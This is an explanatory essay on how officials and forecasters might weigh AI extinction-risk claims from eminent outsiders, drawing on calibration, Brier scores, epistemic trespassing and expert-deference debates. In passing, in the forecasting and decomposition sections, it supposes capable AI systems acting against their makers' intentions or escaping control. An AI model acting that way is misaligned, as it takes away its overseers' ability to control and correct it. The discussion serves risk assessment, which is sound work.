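# How to weigh AI risk judgments from eminent people outside the field

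## What is being asked, and what kinds of authority speak to it

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes very large harm. Some people use the phrase to mean human extinction. Others mean a catastrophe that kills a great many people or leaves humanity alive but no longer in control of its future. Estimates and warnings come from the people who build AI systems, and from Nobel laureates in other subjects, economists, forecasters, politicians and the pope. Many of these speakers are eminent outsiders, meaning that they earned their high standing on questions other than the one about AI they are now answering.

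Governments and forecasters have to decide how to use these statements. Suppose an official drafting rules for AI companies has five. An AI pioneer puts the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. A physics laureate calls the danger grave but gives no number. An economist expects slow change and little chance of disaster. A superforecaster, meaning someone chosen for a record of accurate short-range forecasts, says less than 1%. A religious leader wants binding international rules. The official cannot average the five, since some contain no probability and the rest may concern different events. Ranking the speakers by distinction does not help much either. It is more useful to ask what each statement adds to the others, which depends on what the speaker was in a position to know.

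In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that AI firms were gambling with people's lives. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Scientists at OpenAI also backed the warning, and a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". The researchers know the systems and the official presumably knows something about defence, but neither job gives them a track record in forecasting human extinction.

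### Estimates, values and advice

A statement about AI risk may be an estimate of what is likely, a judgment of what matters, or advice on what to do. "There is a 10% chance of extinction by 2036" is an estimate. "No benefit could justify a 10% chance of extinction" is a judgment of what matters. "Governments should stop companies from training larger models" is advice, which depends on an estimate, a judgment of what matters, and a belief about the consequences of acting, such as whether foreign rivals would stop too.

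Authority on one of these questions need not carry over to the others. An engineer may know better than anyone that a dam has a one in a thousand chance of failing each year. But that knowledge gives the engineer no special say in whether the town below should accept the risk, and it may not help in judging whether an evacuation plan would work.

Public debate often mixes the three together. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) recount this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and add that they would reserve the label for a number about a thousand times lower. Khan and her puzzled listeners could have agreed on the 15% and still disagreed about whether it was good news. The same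 difficulty arises with smaller numbers. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which some people would consider decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a claim in political philosophy, and a reader can share their doubts about forecasting without accepting it.

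Some of the best-known statements about AI risk don't estimate its probability. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many AI scientists signed, ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (Dumont, 2026) covers a July 2026 conference where Nobel laureates and others adopted a declaration that AI should rest on human dignity. It is a mistake to count such texts as votes for a high probability. They are weak evidence of likelihood, because few people demand urgent action against a danger they think negligible, but signatories may have taken that belief from someone else.

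### Kinds of authority

Geoffrey Hinton is the usual example of a person whose authority comes from having built the systems. His 2024 Nobel Prize also shows how little a title may reveal, since it was a physics prize but the committee awarded it for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. Hinton is an insider on how such networks learn, but he has no obvious advantage over a well-read lawyer in judging how armies or regulators would behave in a crisis.

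People who build AI can see unreleased models and failures inside their own laboratories that outsiders cannot. They are also a selected group. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a main reason people become AI researchers is the belief that AI can change the world, which their colleagues then reinforce. Financial interests may lead builders to understate the risks, or give them reasons both to understate and to overstate them, since a frightening product is also an impressive one. Coxon told reporters that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company. If so, that is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right.

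Builders and AI academics also disagree among themselves. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has dismissed the extinction scenario for years. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), three of the five academics answered no.

Knowledge of a related science is less directly relevant. Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Cryptographers study how systems fail when a clever opponent attacks them, which has some bearing on whether safeguards around a capable AI would hold. But expertise in cryptography is little help in judging how likely such an AI is to become an opponent.

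Other speakers are experts on institutions or on the history of earlier dangerous technologies. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. A catastrophe would probably require firms, regulators and governments to miss or ignore warnings, and scholars of institutions have studied how often that happens and why. They may have no special knowledge of what the next generation of models will be able to do.

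A forecasting record is an unusual kind of authority because it doesn't require expertise in any particular subject. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has led the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform that scores predictions on security and policy questions. Lifland also works on AI, so his views draw on subject knowledge as well. Many superforecasters have only their record, and the reason to listen to them is that they have made fewer and smaller errors than other people on questions whose answers are now known.

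Pope Leo XIV's authority comes from his moral office and covers questions of dignity and obligation. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) reports that he discussed AI at length in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, called in May for global rules to oversee the industry, and renewed his warnings in September. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter. According to the *Public Books* essay *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026), this one claims no infallibility and relies on argument alone. Political office differs because a minister or general may have read classified reports. If so, the reports deserve the weight, and the office is only a sign that they might exist.

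Fame and wealth come last because they add least to an estimate of the risk. In October 2025, Prince Harry signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. His signature brought the call to readers who would not otherwise have seen it. It is evidence about the probability of catastrophe only if he had good advisers, and then it would be better to consult them directly.

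One person can hold several of these kinds of authority. Paul Christiano helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human ratings, and later ran safety work at the US government's AI institute. A forecaster reading one of his statements has to ask which part of his career it draws on. AI risk as a whole looks like what philosophers call a hybridized question, one that takes evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer well.

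### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

When Hubinger gives a figure of more than 10%, he is stating a degree of belief, not reporting a frequency as an insurer does when it says that 10% of drivers in a city have an accident each year. One way to interpret such a number is through bets. A person who believes an event is 10% likely should think a ticket that pays $100 if it happens is worth about $10.

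Degrees of belief can be good or bad, and forecasters test them by comparing many predictions with what happened. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

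The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards calibration and also the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. For a forecast of 80% rain:

- It rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- It stays dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The forecaster's score is the average over many forecasts. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. In the rainy town, the forecaster who says 30% every day averages 0.21. A second forecaster says 80% on two days in seven and 10% on the other five, and is well calibrated at both levels. This one averages 0.11, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. (Brier's original formula also counts the error on the event's not happening, which doubles every score, and some tournaments still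 use it.)

All of this needs many forecasts, because a single probability for a one-off event is almost impossible to check on its own. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by 2036, another gives it 1%, and none happens. The first expert had put 90% on that outcome and the second 99%, so the result favours the second by 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1, which is very weak evidence. A catastrophe would favour the first expert by ten to one, but if it were extinction, nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

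### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Forecasters usually assess a single event by looking at similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. For car accidents, a reference class is easy to find. Where past cases are missing, a good theory can sometimes replace them. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of that risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones from the relation between size and frequency. They can also use physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to wreck global agriculture.

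AI offers neither. Proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The harm that AI has already done is not a good basis for an estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal observes that AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend, and that a trend would describe present technology, not the future systems that people worry about. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public takes Hubinger's number for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. When Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked in 2011 for the chance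 of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

These objections apply to low estimates as well as high ones. An expert who puts the risk at one in a million has no more past cases to cite than one who puts it at 10%.

Disputed definitions make these judgments harder to compare. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's campaigning book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects figures from prominent researchers, but few of the figures are estimates of the same thing. In 2023, Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity would have irreversibly ruined its future by then. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic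 researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This time he was describing a different harm with a nearer date, and he gave no number.

Hinton is quoted as giving two different figures. Snoswell and colleagues cite 10 to 20% for extinction within three decades, while the campaign page lists more than 50% for "the existential threat", with no date. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own view and the lower one allows for people who disagree with him. An analyst who averages the lower figure with the sceptics' estimates therefore counts the sceptics twice. Another complaint, made on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, is that a single number hides what the speaker assumes about society's response. Someone may say 50% because they think the world cannot prevent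 disaster, or because they think it could but probably won't, and those beliefs call for very different advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, for rare events, we cannot set people's reasons aside and trust whoever has the best record. They support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so may overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G errs on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. For a 95% chance that F's Brier score beats G's, each would have to answer on the order of a trillion questions. That figure assumes F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel, and by similar arithmetic roughly a hundred thousand would be enough. The argument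 still holds, because no tournament asks one person anything near that many.

Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus draws a different conclusion in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), which defends probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and as a way to hold people to account by tracking who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at forecasting milestones, such as test results or economic effects, is evidence of skill at forecasting later milestones. The remaining dispute is whether it is also evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe. It probably is for some of the steps that could lead to one. A person who has repeatedly misjudged how fast AI improves should lose some credit on any forecast that depends on that speed. No milestone has yet tested forecasts of whether a very capable system would escape control.

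Nobody can score forecasts of the catastrophe itself, so the evidence about whom to trust is indirect. Philosophers have asked when a person is at fault for judging outside their own field, and which fields the AI question draws on. Historical cases include eminent scientists who judged outside their field and were right, and others who were badly wrong. Psychologists have scored specialists, outsiders and famous experts on thousands of political and economic forecasts. Risk analysts have tested experts on questions with known answers before deciding how much weight to give their judgments. More recently, tournaments and panels have put AI questions to domain experts (people chosen for their knowledge of the subject) and superforecasters. Open letters record which statements people were willing to sign. After weighing this evidence, an official still needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines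 several people's probabilities into one.

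## When judging outside one's field is a fault

Epistemic trespassing means judging a question in a field where one lacks the evidence or skills that expertise there requires. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) named the practice and set off a debate among philosophers about when it is a fault. Its main example is Linus Pauling, the chemist and double Nobel laureate who promoted vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Other examples are the biologist Richard Dawkins on religion and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who has called philosophy "useless". Philosophers trespass too. Reviewers of Colin McGinn's 2011 book on disgust complained that he had ignored the scientific research on it, and McGinn replied that his main question was one for philosophy alone.

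Ballantyne criticises holding a confident opinion about matters one is not equipped to judge. He thinks that ordinary researchers do this often, usually without noticing, because so many questions now span several fields. A curious chemist may still read medical journals, ask doctors questions and suggest experiments.

### Fields, evidence and skills

Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions. A field can be much narrower than a university department, and two fields can share questions, as biochemistry and molecular biology do. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Ballantyne defines expertise by this intellectual competence, not by the credentials that let a person speak with authority. Experts can still be wrong. Many of Newton's views were mistaken, but he was an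 expert on the physics of his day because he had enough of the evidence and knew how to use it.

Some hybridized questions clearly belong to several fields from the start. Researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to explain the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Other questions become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will mainly by analysing concepts and inventing thought experiments. Then neuroscientists reported unconscious precursors of apparently free choices, and other researchers began to test what influences people's reactions to the thought experiments. A philosopher who was well equipped to judge whether people have free will in 1970 might therefore not be today, even if they have forgotten nothing they knew then.

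An expert judging a question outside their field can fall short in three ways. They may lack both the evidence and the skills of the other field. They may have the skills but not have seen the evidence, like a statistician who could interpret a vaccine trial but has never read one. Or they may have the evidence but be unable to interpret it, like a chemist who reads eighteenth-century letters without a historian's sense of which writers to believe.

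According to Ballantyne, experts who accept a claim but recognize that they lack another field's evidence about it, or the skills to evaluate that evidence, have reason to be less confident in the claim. The exception is when they have reason to accept a defence, meaning a reason to think that they have broken no rule of good judgment in this case. Recognizing what they lack gives them what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how a person arrived at a belief. For example, someone who learns that they added up a restaurant bill after four glasses of wine has learned nothing about the bill itself, but has good reason to check the total.

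The principle needs the exception because ignoring some of the evidence is often sensible. A mechanic may know two reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can reasonably stop there. But experts who know a question is hybridized can't treat their own field's methods as the quick test, because they have reason to doubt those methods are enough.

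Ballantyne doesn't say how far confidence should fall, which is a large gap in the theory for a forecaster. An expert who drops from 95% to 90% has followed the principle, and so has one who drops to 50%.

Experts can stop trespassing on another field by learning it. When scientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Alfred Mele studied enough of the science to judge what it meant for the debate. Experts can also answer only the part of the question that their own field covers, or speak conditionally. An economist can say what would happen to wages if machines could do most jobs, and leave others to judge whether machines will be able to. But the narrower question may also require knowledge from more than one field. For example, philosophers ask whether free will is compatible with a universe in which earlier events determine later ones. The answer depends partly on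 what laws of nature are, and psychological experiments on people's intuitions also bear on it.

### Three defences

Many experts will want neither to study another field nor to keep quiet about it. They can claim to be exceptions, and Ballantyne considers three possible grounds for this claim.

An expert may defend a judgment about another field by saying that the field has nothing relevant to offer. This defense is sound against astrology, because astrologers' skills, which most scientists lack, are not a reliable way of finding anything out. It is also sound if the other field's evidence could only strengthen the expert's view, though in live disputes the evidence usually points in several directions. But it is hard for outsiders to know that a field is worthless, even though it is easy to say so. Ballantyne reports that many philosophers from other specialties have told him that a famous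 problem in the theory of knowledge was "a complete waste of time". A person who studies a field closely enough to show that it is worthless may well have become an expert in it.

The defence is stronger against a field whose members lack the expertise they claim. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks such fields can arise, and in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* he calls what they do epistemic squatting. Smith grants that letting experts decide who belongs to their field often produces good results, but it also lets a group hold intellectual territory by certifying its own members. His examples are string theorists, who in his view kept promising experimental tests that never came, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists, some of whom won Nobel prizes for models that he thinks bore little resemblance to reality. Most of the criticism that exposed both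 groups came from scholars in neighbouring fields. Smith also asks who gave philosophers of religion the right to exclude Dawkins, since religion had been Dawkins's main subject for at least a decade, and clergy or sociologists might have as good a claim to it as philosophers.

Smith is right that membership of a group is a poor test of expertise, but Ballantyne's definition of trespassing does not use it. On that definition, Dawkins trespasses only if he lacks the evidence or skills that the questions need, regardless of his job title or what philosophers think of him. The definition is hard to apply because somebody must decide which evidence and skills a question needs, and the people usually consulted are those already working on it. This is less worrying in chemistry, where experts can produce results that outsiders can check, than in fields without such tests.

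An expert may instead claim that evidence from their own field settles the matter, whatever other fields might add. But if the evidence were conclusive, other people's continued disagreement would need explaining. Sometimes there is a good explanation, such as that the finding is new and few people have seen it. More often, Ballantyne thinks, experts should suspect that their evidence is weaker than it looks.

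### Whether skills transfer

The remaining defence is that the expert's skills carry over to the new field. Ballantyne expects this defence to be among the most common. Dawkins has written that he cannot see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack, and Tyson may believe that scientific training teaches all the critical thinking that philosophy requires. Even where the skills do carry over, expertise also requires knowing the field's evidence, which the person may still not have seen.

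In a classic experiment on the transfer of learning, run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at a target under water. In the 1941 version, they used BB guns. Because water bends light, a boy who aimed straight at where the target seemed to be was almost certain to miss. The experimenters explained this to only one group of boys. When they changed the depth of the target, that group needed fewer shots to hit it than the other.

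Transfer succeeded there, but the new task was very similar to the old one. The boys were in the same place, with the same kind of gun, a short time later. Psychologists call this near transfer. Far transfer, where the subject or the setting is very different, has much weaker support. Researchers in Brazil found that children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare because they did not see that it had the same underlying structure.

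People also transfer skills to places where they don't belong. Experimenters included this problem among ordinary mathematics exercises for school students: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? About three quarters of the students answered with a number. A fifth-grader who had answered 36 said it was easy because "I only had to add". Eminent scientists may be doing something similar, and may find it just as easy, when they treat a question about war or politics as a problem in physics.

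A study of historians gives a better idea of what to expect from experts in neighbouring fields. In 1991 the psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave professional historians and high-school students fragmentary and conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution. The historians examined who had written each document and why, while the students relied on their own experience. Specialists in American history did best, but historians with other specialties still did better than the students. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) say in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf* that skills are generally less likely to transfer the further a person moves from their own field.

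Ballantyne gives two further reasons for doubt. The first is that trespassers usually have no record of good judgment in the new field, and their record in the old one is a poor substitute. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims to play bebop in the style of Oscar Peterson, it is sensible to ask for a performance. The second is that general habits of careful thought depend on knowledge of the field. "Consider other explanations" is good advice, but a person who doesn't know the field may be unable to think of the explanations that matter.

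On Noahpinion, Smith complains that the evidence for all this amounts to little more than the underwater target experiment, but there are more studies than that. He is more convincing when he says that transfer must vary a great deal from one pair of fields to another. Of the experiments that Ballantyne describes, only Wineburg's tested professional experts, and it found that skills from a neighbouring field were of some use. The case against eminent scientists transferring their skills to distant fields rests largely on studies of schoolchildren and people solving puzzles.

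Smith also offers evidence that distance can help. Three business researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough that people would wear it. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other fields than for its own. This supports asking outsiders for ideas, which Ballantyne never opposed, but it doesn't show that their verdicts are correct. A manufacturer can test an odd suggestion about knee pads and discard it if it fails, whereas people who hear a confident verdict on a drug or a war often can't test it before they must act.

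Ballantyne argues, citing the Dunning–Kruger effect, that trespassers will seldom notice the problem themselves. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that people who know little about a subject tend to be unaware of how little they know, because they would need the missing knowledge to recognize their mistakes. Ballantyne therefore predicts that many trespassers will remain sure of themselves. If so, his principle will help least where it is most needed, because it applies to experts who recognize that they have strayed, and they are probably more careful than most to begin with. A listener therefore should not take an outsider's confidence as a sign that the outsider has a good defence.

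### Authority, disclaimers and deference

A plumber and a famous chemist who hold the same firm views on vaccines, and know equally little about them, judge equally badly, but the chemist seems to do something worse. DiPaolo (2022) argues that an account of trespassing, or judging outside one's field, should explain why the speaker's expertise matters and should also cover speakers who never admit to trespassing. On his view, trespassers do wrong by abusing their expert authority, neglecting how vulnerable novices are. People who cannot check the chemist's reasoning may rely on a reputation earned in another field, even if the chemist never told them to. *Pseudoexpertise* points out that Tyson, for example, doesn't claim to be an expert in philosophy when he makes remarks about it.

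If the fault lies in using one's authority outside one's field, a disclaimer might fix it. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that experts who speak outside their field should say so whenever listeners could reasonably take them to be speaking as experts. Satta (2022) argues in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* that this is not enough in court. American federal courts let ordinary witnesses testify about what they perceived, and let expert witnesses go further only because of their expertise. Once an expert says that a claim lies outside their competence, the court has no reason to hear it from them.

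The danger is clear from one of Satta's cases. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face during an attempted escape, and the state charged him with attempted murder. The charge required an act that could have caused death, and saliva does not transmit HIV. Four people testified as experts on the virus:

- A psychologist with no medical training said that a person could become infected by being spat on.
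- An orthopaedic surgeon who had begun researching AIDS on her own agreed.
- An infectious-disease physician called the possibility "low but certainly not zero".
- A professor of medicine and microbiology who directed research on HIV said that nobody had ever shown that saliva could transmit it.

The jury convicted Weeks. An appeals court upheld the verdict because the jurors had chosen to believe the witnesses who said transmission was possible.

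No judge screens people who give newspaper interviews as they would expert witnesses, so a disclaimer may be the most anyone can ask for outside the courts. To give one, speakers must know where their expertise ends, which is often unclear. In *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, one interviewee objected to colleagues who move between areas without saying which ones they know. But the interviewees also found it hard in practice to say where one area of expertise ends and the next begins. Some thought their scientific training let them speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson but less than a specialist.

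The philosopher J. C. Watson thinks that judging outside one's field is warranted more often than Ballantyne allows. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts Watson's point that experts may properly question the conclusions of people in a closely related field. A pharmacist who sees that a surgeon has prescribed two drugs that interact dangerously should speak up. Levy would reserve the word "trespassing" for reaching a verdict in another field from one's own assessment of the evidence. A physicist who repeats what climate scientists have found is relying on their testimony, and so is not trespassing in this sense.

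In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley say that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. They nevertheless think the judgments of such outsiders are seldom justified, because justification also requires knowing how, and to whom, to defer. By deference they mean taking the field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously and being careful about when to dissent, not simply obeying. People learn this from long experience in a field. An intelligent visitor who has read all the papers may still mistake a settled dispute for an open one.

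Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests that they should never do so alone. *Friend or Foe?* criticises the purely negative view of trespassing, arguing that it has been essential to the advance of science and is now almost unavoidable, and Ballantyne agrees on the second point. He compares consulting a colleague from the other field to using an easement, a legal right to cross someone else's land. Outsiders who test their answer on such a colleague, and hear that it sounds right, have more reason to believe it. Ballantyne concedes that an outsider may not be able to tell whether the colleague is representative of the field or an eccentric. Anyone who listens to experts without being one has the same problem.

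### How listeners choose between experts

Philosophers call a person without expertise in a field a novice. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should decide which of two or more rival experts is the most credible. The novice cannot settle the dispute directly, because that would take the very knowledge they lack. Goldman's proposal was to assess the people instead, using five kinds of evidence:

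- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- whether other experts agree
- how people in a position to assess experts, including those who award credentials, rate each of them
- what interests and biases each expert has
- each expert's track record, especially of successful predictions

Levy accepts that these are signs of a reliable expert and that people do use them, but he denies that they can guide novices who really don't know whom to trust. In a public debate, a novice can tell who replies more smoothly, but a well-prepared industry spokesman may reply more smoothly than an honest scientist who is a poor speaker. Only someone who understands the subject can tell whether a smooth reply is a good one.

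Credentials help when only one side has them. In long-running disputes both sides usually do. Frederick Seitz, who had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his support to campaigners whom historians have called "merchants of doubt" for their part in disputes over tobacco and climate change. A novice could ask people who assess experts for a living, but would then have to decide which of them to trust. (Agreement among many experts is only as good as their independence from one another, which is hard to judge from outside.)

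Interests are just as hard to compare. Oil money may influence people who deny climate change, but climate scientists depend on grants and care about their reputations, and researchers in psychology and other fields have published many unreliable findings under the same pressures. Levy does not think the two kinds of incentive distort judgment equally, but he argues that a novice who seriously wonders whom to believe would need to know a good deal about how science works to see the difference.

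An expert's track record may be a better guide, but novices can judge only part of it. Anyone can see whether a repaired car runs, but new brake pads that work well show only that the mechanic fitted them properly, not that the old ones needed replacing. Success is even harder to define for public policy. When economists and epidemiologists argued over COVID lockdowns, they disagreed partly about how many deaths an economic slowdown causes. Research has linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Levy doubts that a novice could tell whose predictions came true when specialists can't agree on what happened last time.

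Levy concludes that novices who use Goldman's criteria to settle disputes between experts are themselves trespassing, because they are judging matters that take expertise. Even deciding who counts as a trespasser can take expertise. Climate science uses a great deal of physics, so it is hard to say whether William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change, is outside his field. According to Levy, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities trusts the professors they appoint, and someone who trusts rival institutions reasons the same way and ends up with different experts. Applying the criteria more conscientiously would not help someone who began by trusting the wrong institutions. Levy would rather change people's surroundings so that reliable sources reach more of them and genuine experts are easier to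 see than charlatans.

Eminent people are no better off than laypeople when they listen to experts in other fields. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* counts experts from other fields as laypeople when epidemiologists disagree, because they usually have only a broad grasp of the science. It also warns of the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency of people to think they understand how something works much better than they do.

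Some evidence suggests that novices can learn a little about how a field works without mastering it, and that this may affect whom they trust. Ballantyne and Dunning describe a survey from Dunning's laboratory that tested people's knowledge of how the scientific method limits what scientists can claim. Those who lacked this knowledge were far more likely to dismiss scientists' conclusions on vaccines, climate change, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. But a survey cannot show whether the knowledge or the trust came first. People who already trust scientists may take more interest in their methods.

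Satta, who is more hopeful than Levy about novices, thinks that judges and jurors can often recognize moderate or severe trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record. The Weeks trial supports him only in part. Anyone could have seen that a psychologist was an unlikely expert on a virus, but the jury convicted anyway. The physician who slightly overstated the risk was a specialist in infectious diseases, so jurors could not have detected his overstatement from his credentials.

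Levy's argument is strongest when both sides are sophisticated and the listener can't collect evidence beyond what they choose to publish. He says that a track record clear enough for novices to use would already have ended the dispute, but this assumes that somebody kept the record. Most famous people who comment on public affairs have never had their predictions scored. A government department could ask them for dated probabilities and start scoring them.

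### From the speaker's confidence to the listener's weight

Levy's rule for listeners is to treat an outsider's claims as unreliable when they conflict with those of the field's experts, unless there are clear signs that the whole field is corrupt, such as a bad record across it. This is sensible for vitamin C. It gives less guidance on a question that draws on several fields, as AI risk appears to, if few or none of the speakers have all the expertise it requires. Each of them is then an outsider to part of the question, and that alone does not favour one over another. A listener has to ask how much expertise each speaker lacks and how much that affects the answer.

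Ballantyne's principle concerns how sure a speaker should be, so a listener cannot use it to work out how much to discount the speaker's judgment. Suppose a city official thinks there is a 20% chance that a bridge has a hidden flaw. A famous chemist looks at the bridge and announces with 95% confidence that it is flawed. The official knows from past cases that outsiders like the chemist raise the alarm about 60% of flawed bridges and 30% of sound ones. An alarm is therefore twice as likely when there is a flaw, so it doubles the odds of a flaw from 1:4 to 2:4, which is a probability of 33%. The official should raise the estimate from 20% to 33% rather than ignore the chemist or adopt the chemist's 95%.

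Suppose the chemist and all similar outsiders read Ballantyne and start to say "60%" where they used to say "95%". If they still raise the alarm about the same bridges, the official's estimate should still be 33%. The change helps people who would have taken the 95% at face value, but makes no difference to a listener who had already allowed for the outsiders' overconfidence.

A chemist who defers to a structural engineer avoids trespassing and probably holds a more accurate belief, but gives no new evidence to an official who has already heard from the engineer. Suppose an engineer also examines the bridge, and that engineers raise the alarm about 80% of flawed bridges and 10% of sound ones. The engineer's alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by eight, so on its own it raises the official's probability from 20% to 67%. If the chemist reached the same verdict separately, and the two tend to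 make unrelated mistakes, the odds double and the probability rises to 80%. If the chemist is only repeating the engineer's verdict, it stays at 67%.

Discounting an opinion is also different from believing the opposite. An official who ignores the chemist's alarm goes back to the original estimate of 20%, not to zero. The same discount applies to an outsider's reassurance. With the rates above, an all-clear from the chemist would lower the official's estimate from 20% to 12.5%, however certain the chemist sounded.

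Satta gives three reasons for jurors to count trespassing against a claim: the witness is less likely to be reliable, is less trustworthy, and may have been called because no qualified expert was willing to say the same thing. The third reason depends on the setting. A party to a lawsuit looks for the best witness it can get, so if it calls an orthopaedic surgeon to testify about a virus, that suggests virologists declined. When a laureate writes a newspaper article unprompted, nobody has looked for a specialist first, so the article doesn't suggest that specialists declined. The reader can still check whether any specialists agree.

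The percentages for the chemist and the engineer are invented. The research on transfer suggests that outsiders' alarms become less informative as the outsiders move further from their own subject, but it does not show how quickly. To replace the invented percentages with real ones, an official would need records of how often outsiders and specialists were right on questions with known answers.

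## Which expertise the AI risk question calls for

An official deciding whose judgment of AI risk to rely on can begin by splitting the question into parts. For AI to cause a catastrophe by some date, somebody must build systems capable of causing one. Those systems must act against their makers' intentions, or people must misuse them. Safeguards and institutions must also fail to contain the harm.

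Few people know much about every part of the AI risk question. Engineers who train the largest models are the best source on what such models will be able to do next year, because they see results before anyone else. Longer-range forecasts also depend on whether companies can keep paying for more chips and electricity, which economists and energy analysts may judge at least as well as engineers. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers want, are the people to ask whether a capable system would act against its makers' intentions. On misuse, virologists know at which steps most people who try to make a biological weapon fail, and intelligence officers may know who is trying. Containment is mostly a question for people who have run or studied regulators, armed forces or safety systems.

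### Putting numbers on the parts

Suppose a panel wants the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. All the figures here are invented:

- Somebody builds systems capable of this by 2050: 0.8
- If so, the systems turn against their makers' intentions, or people misuse them, in a way that could kill this many: 0.2
- If that happens too, safeguards and institutions fail to contain the harm: 0.1

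The panel multiplies the three probabilities and gets 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016, or 1.6%. Then a scholar of regulation describes past disasters in which inspectors missed or ignored the warnings, and persuades the panel to raise the last number to 0.4. This quadruples the estimate to 6.4%, even though the scholar may know nothing about neural networks.

An AI engineer who convinces the same panel that capable systems are certain to arrive by 2050 has much less effect, raising the first probability from 0.8 to 1 and the total from 1.6% to 2%. The engineer could lower the total a lot, though, by showing that progress is about to stall. How much an expert can change the total depends partly on how far the probability they know about can still move.

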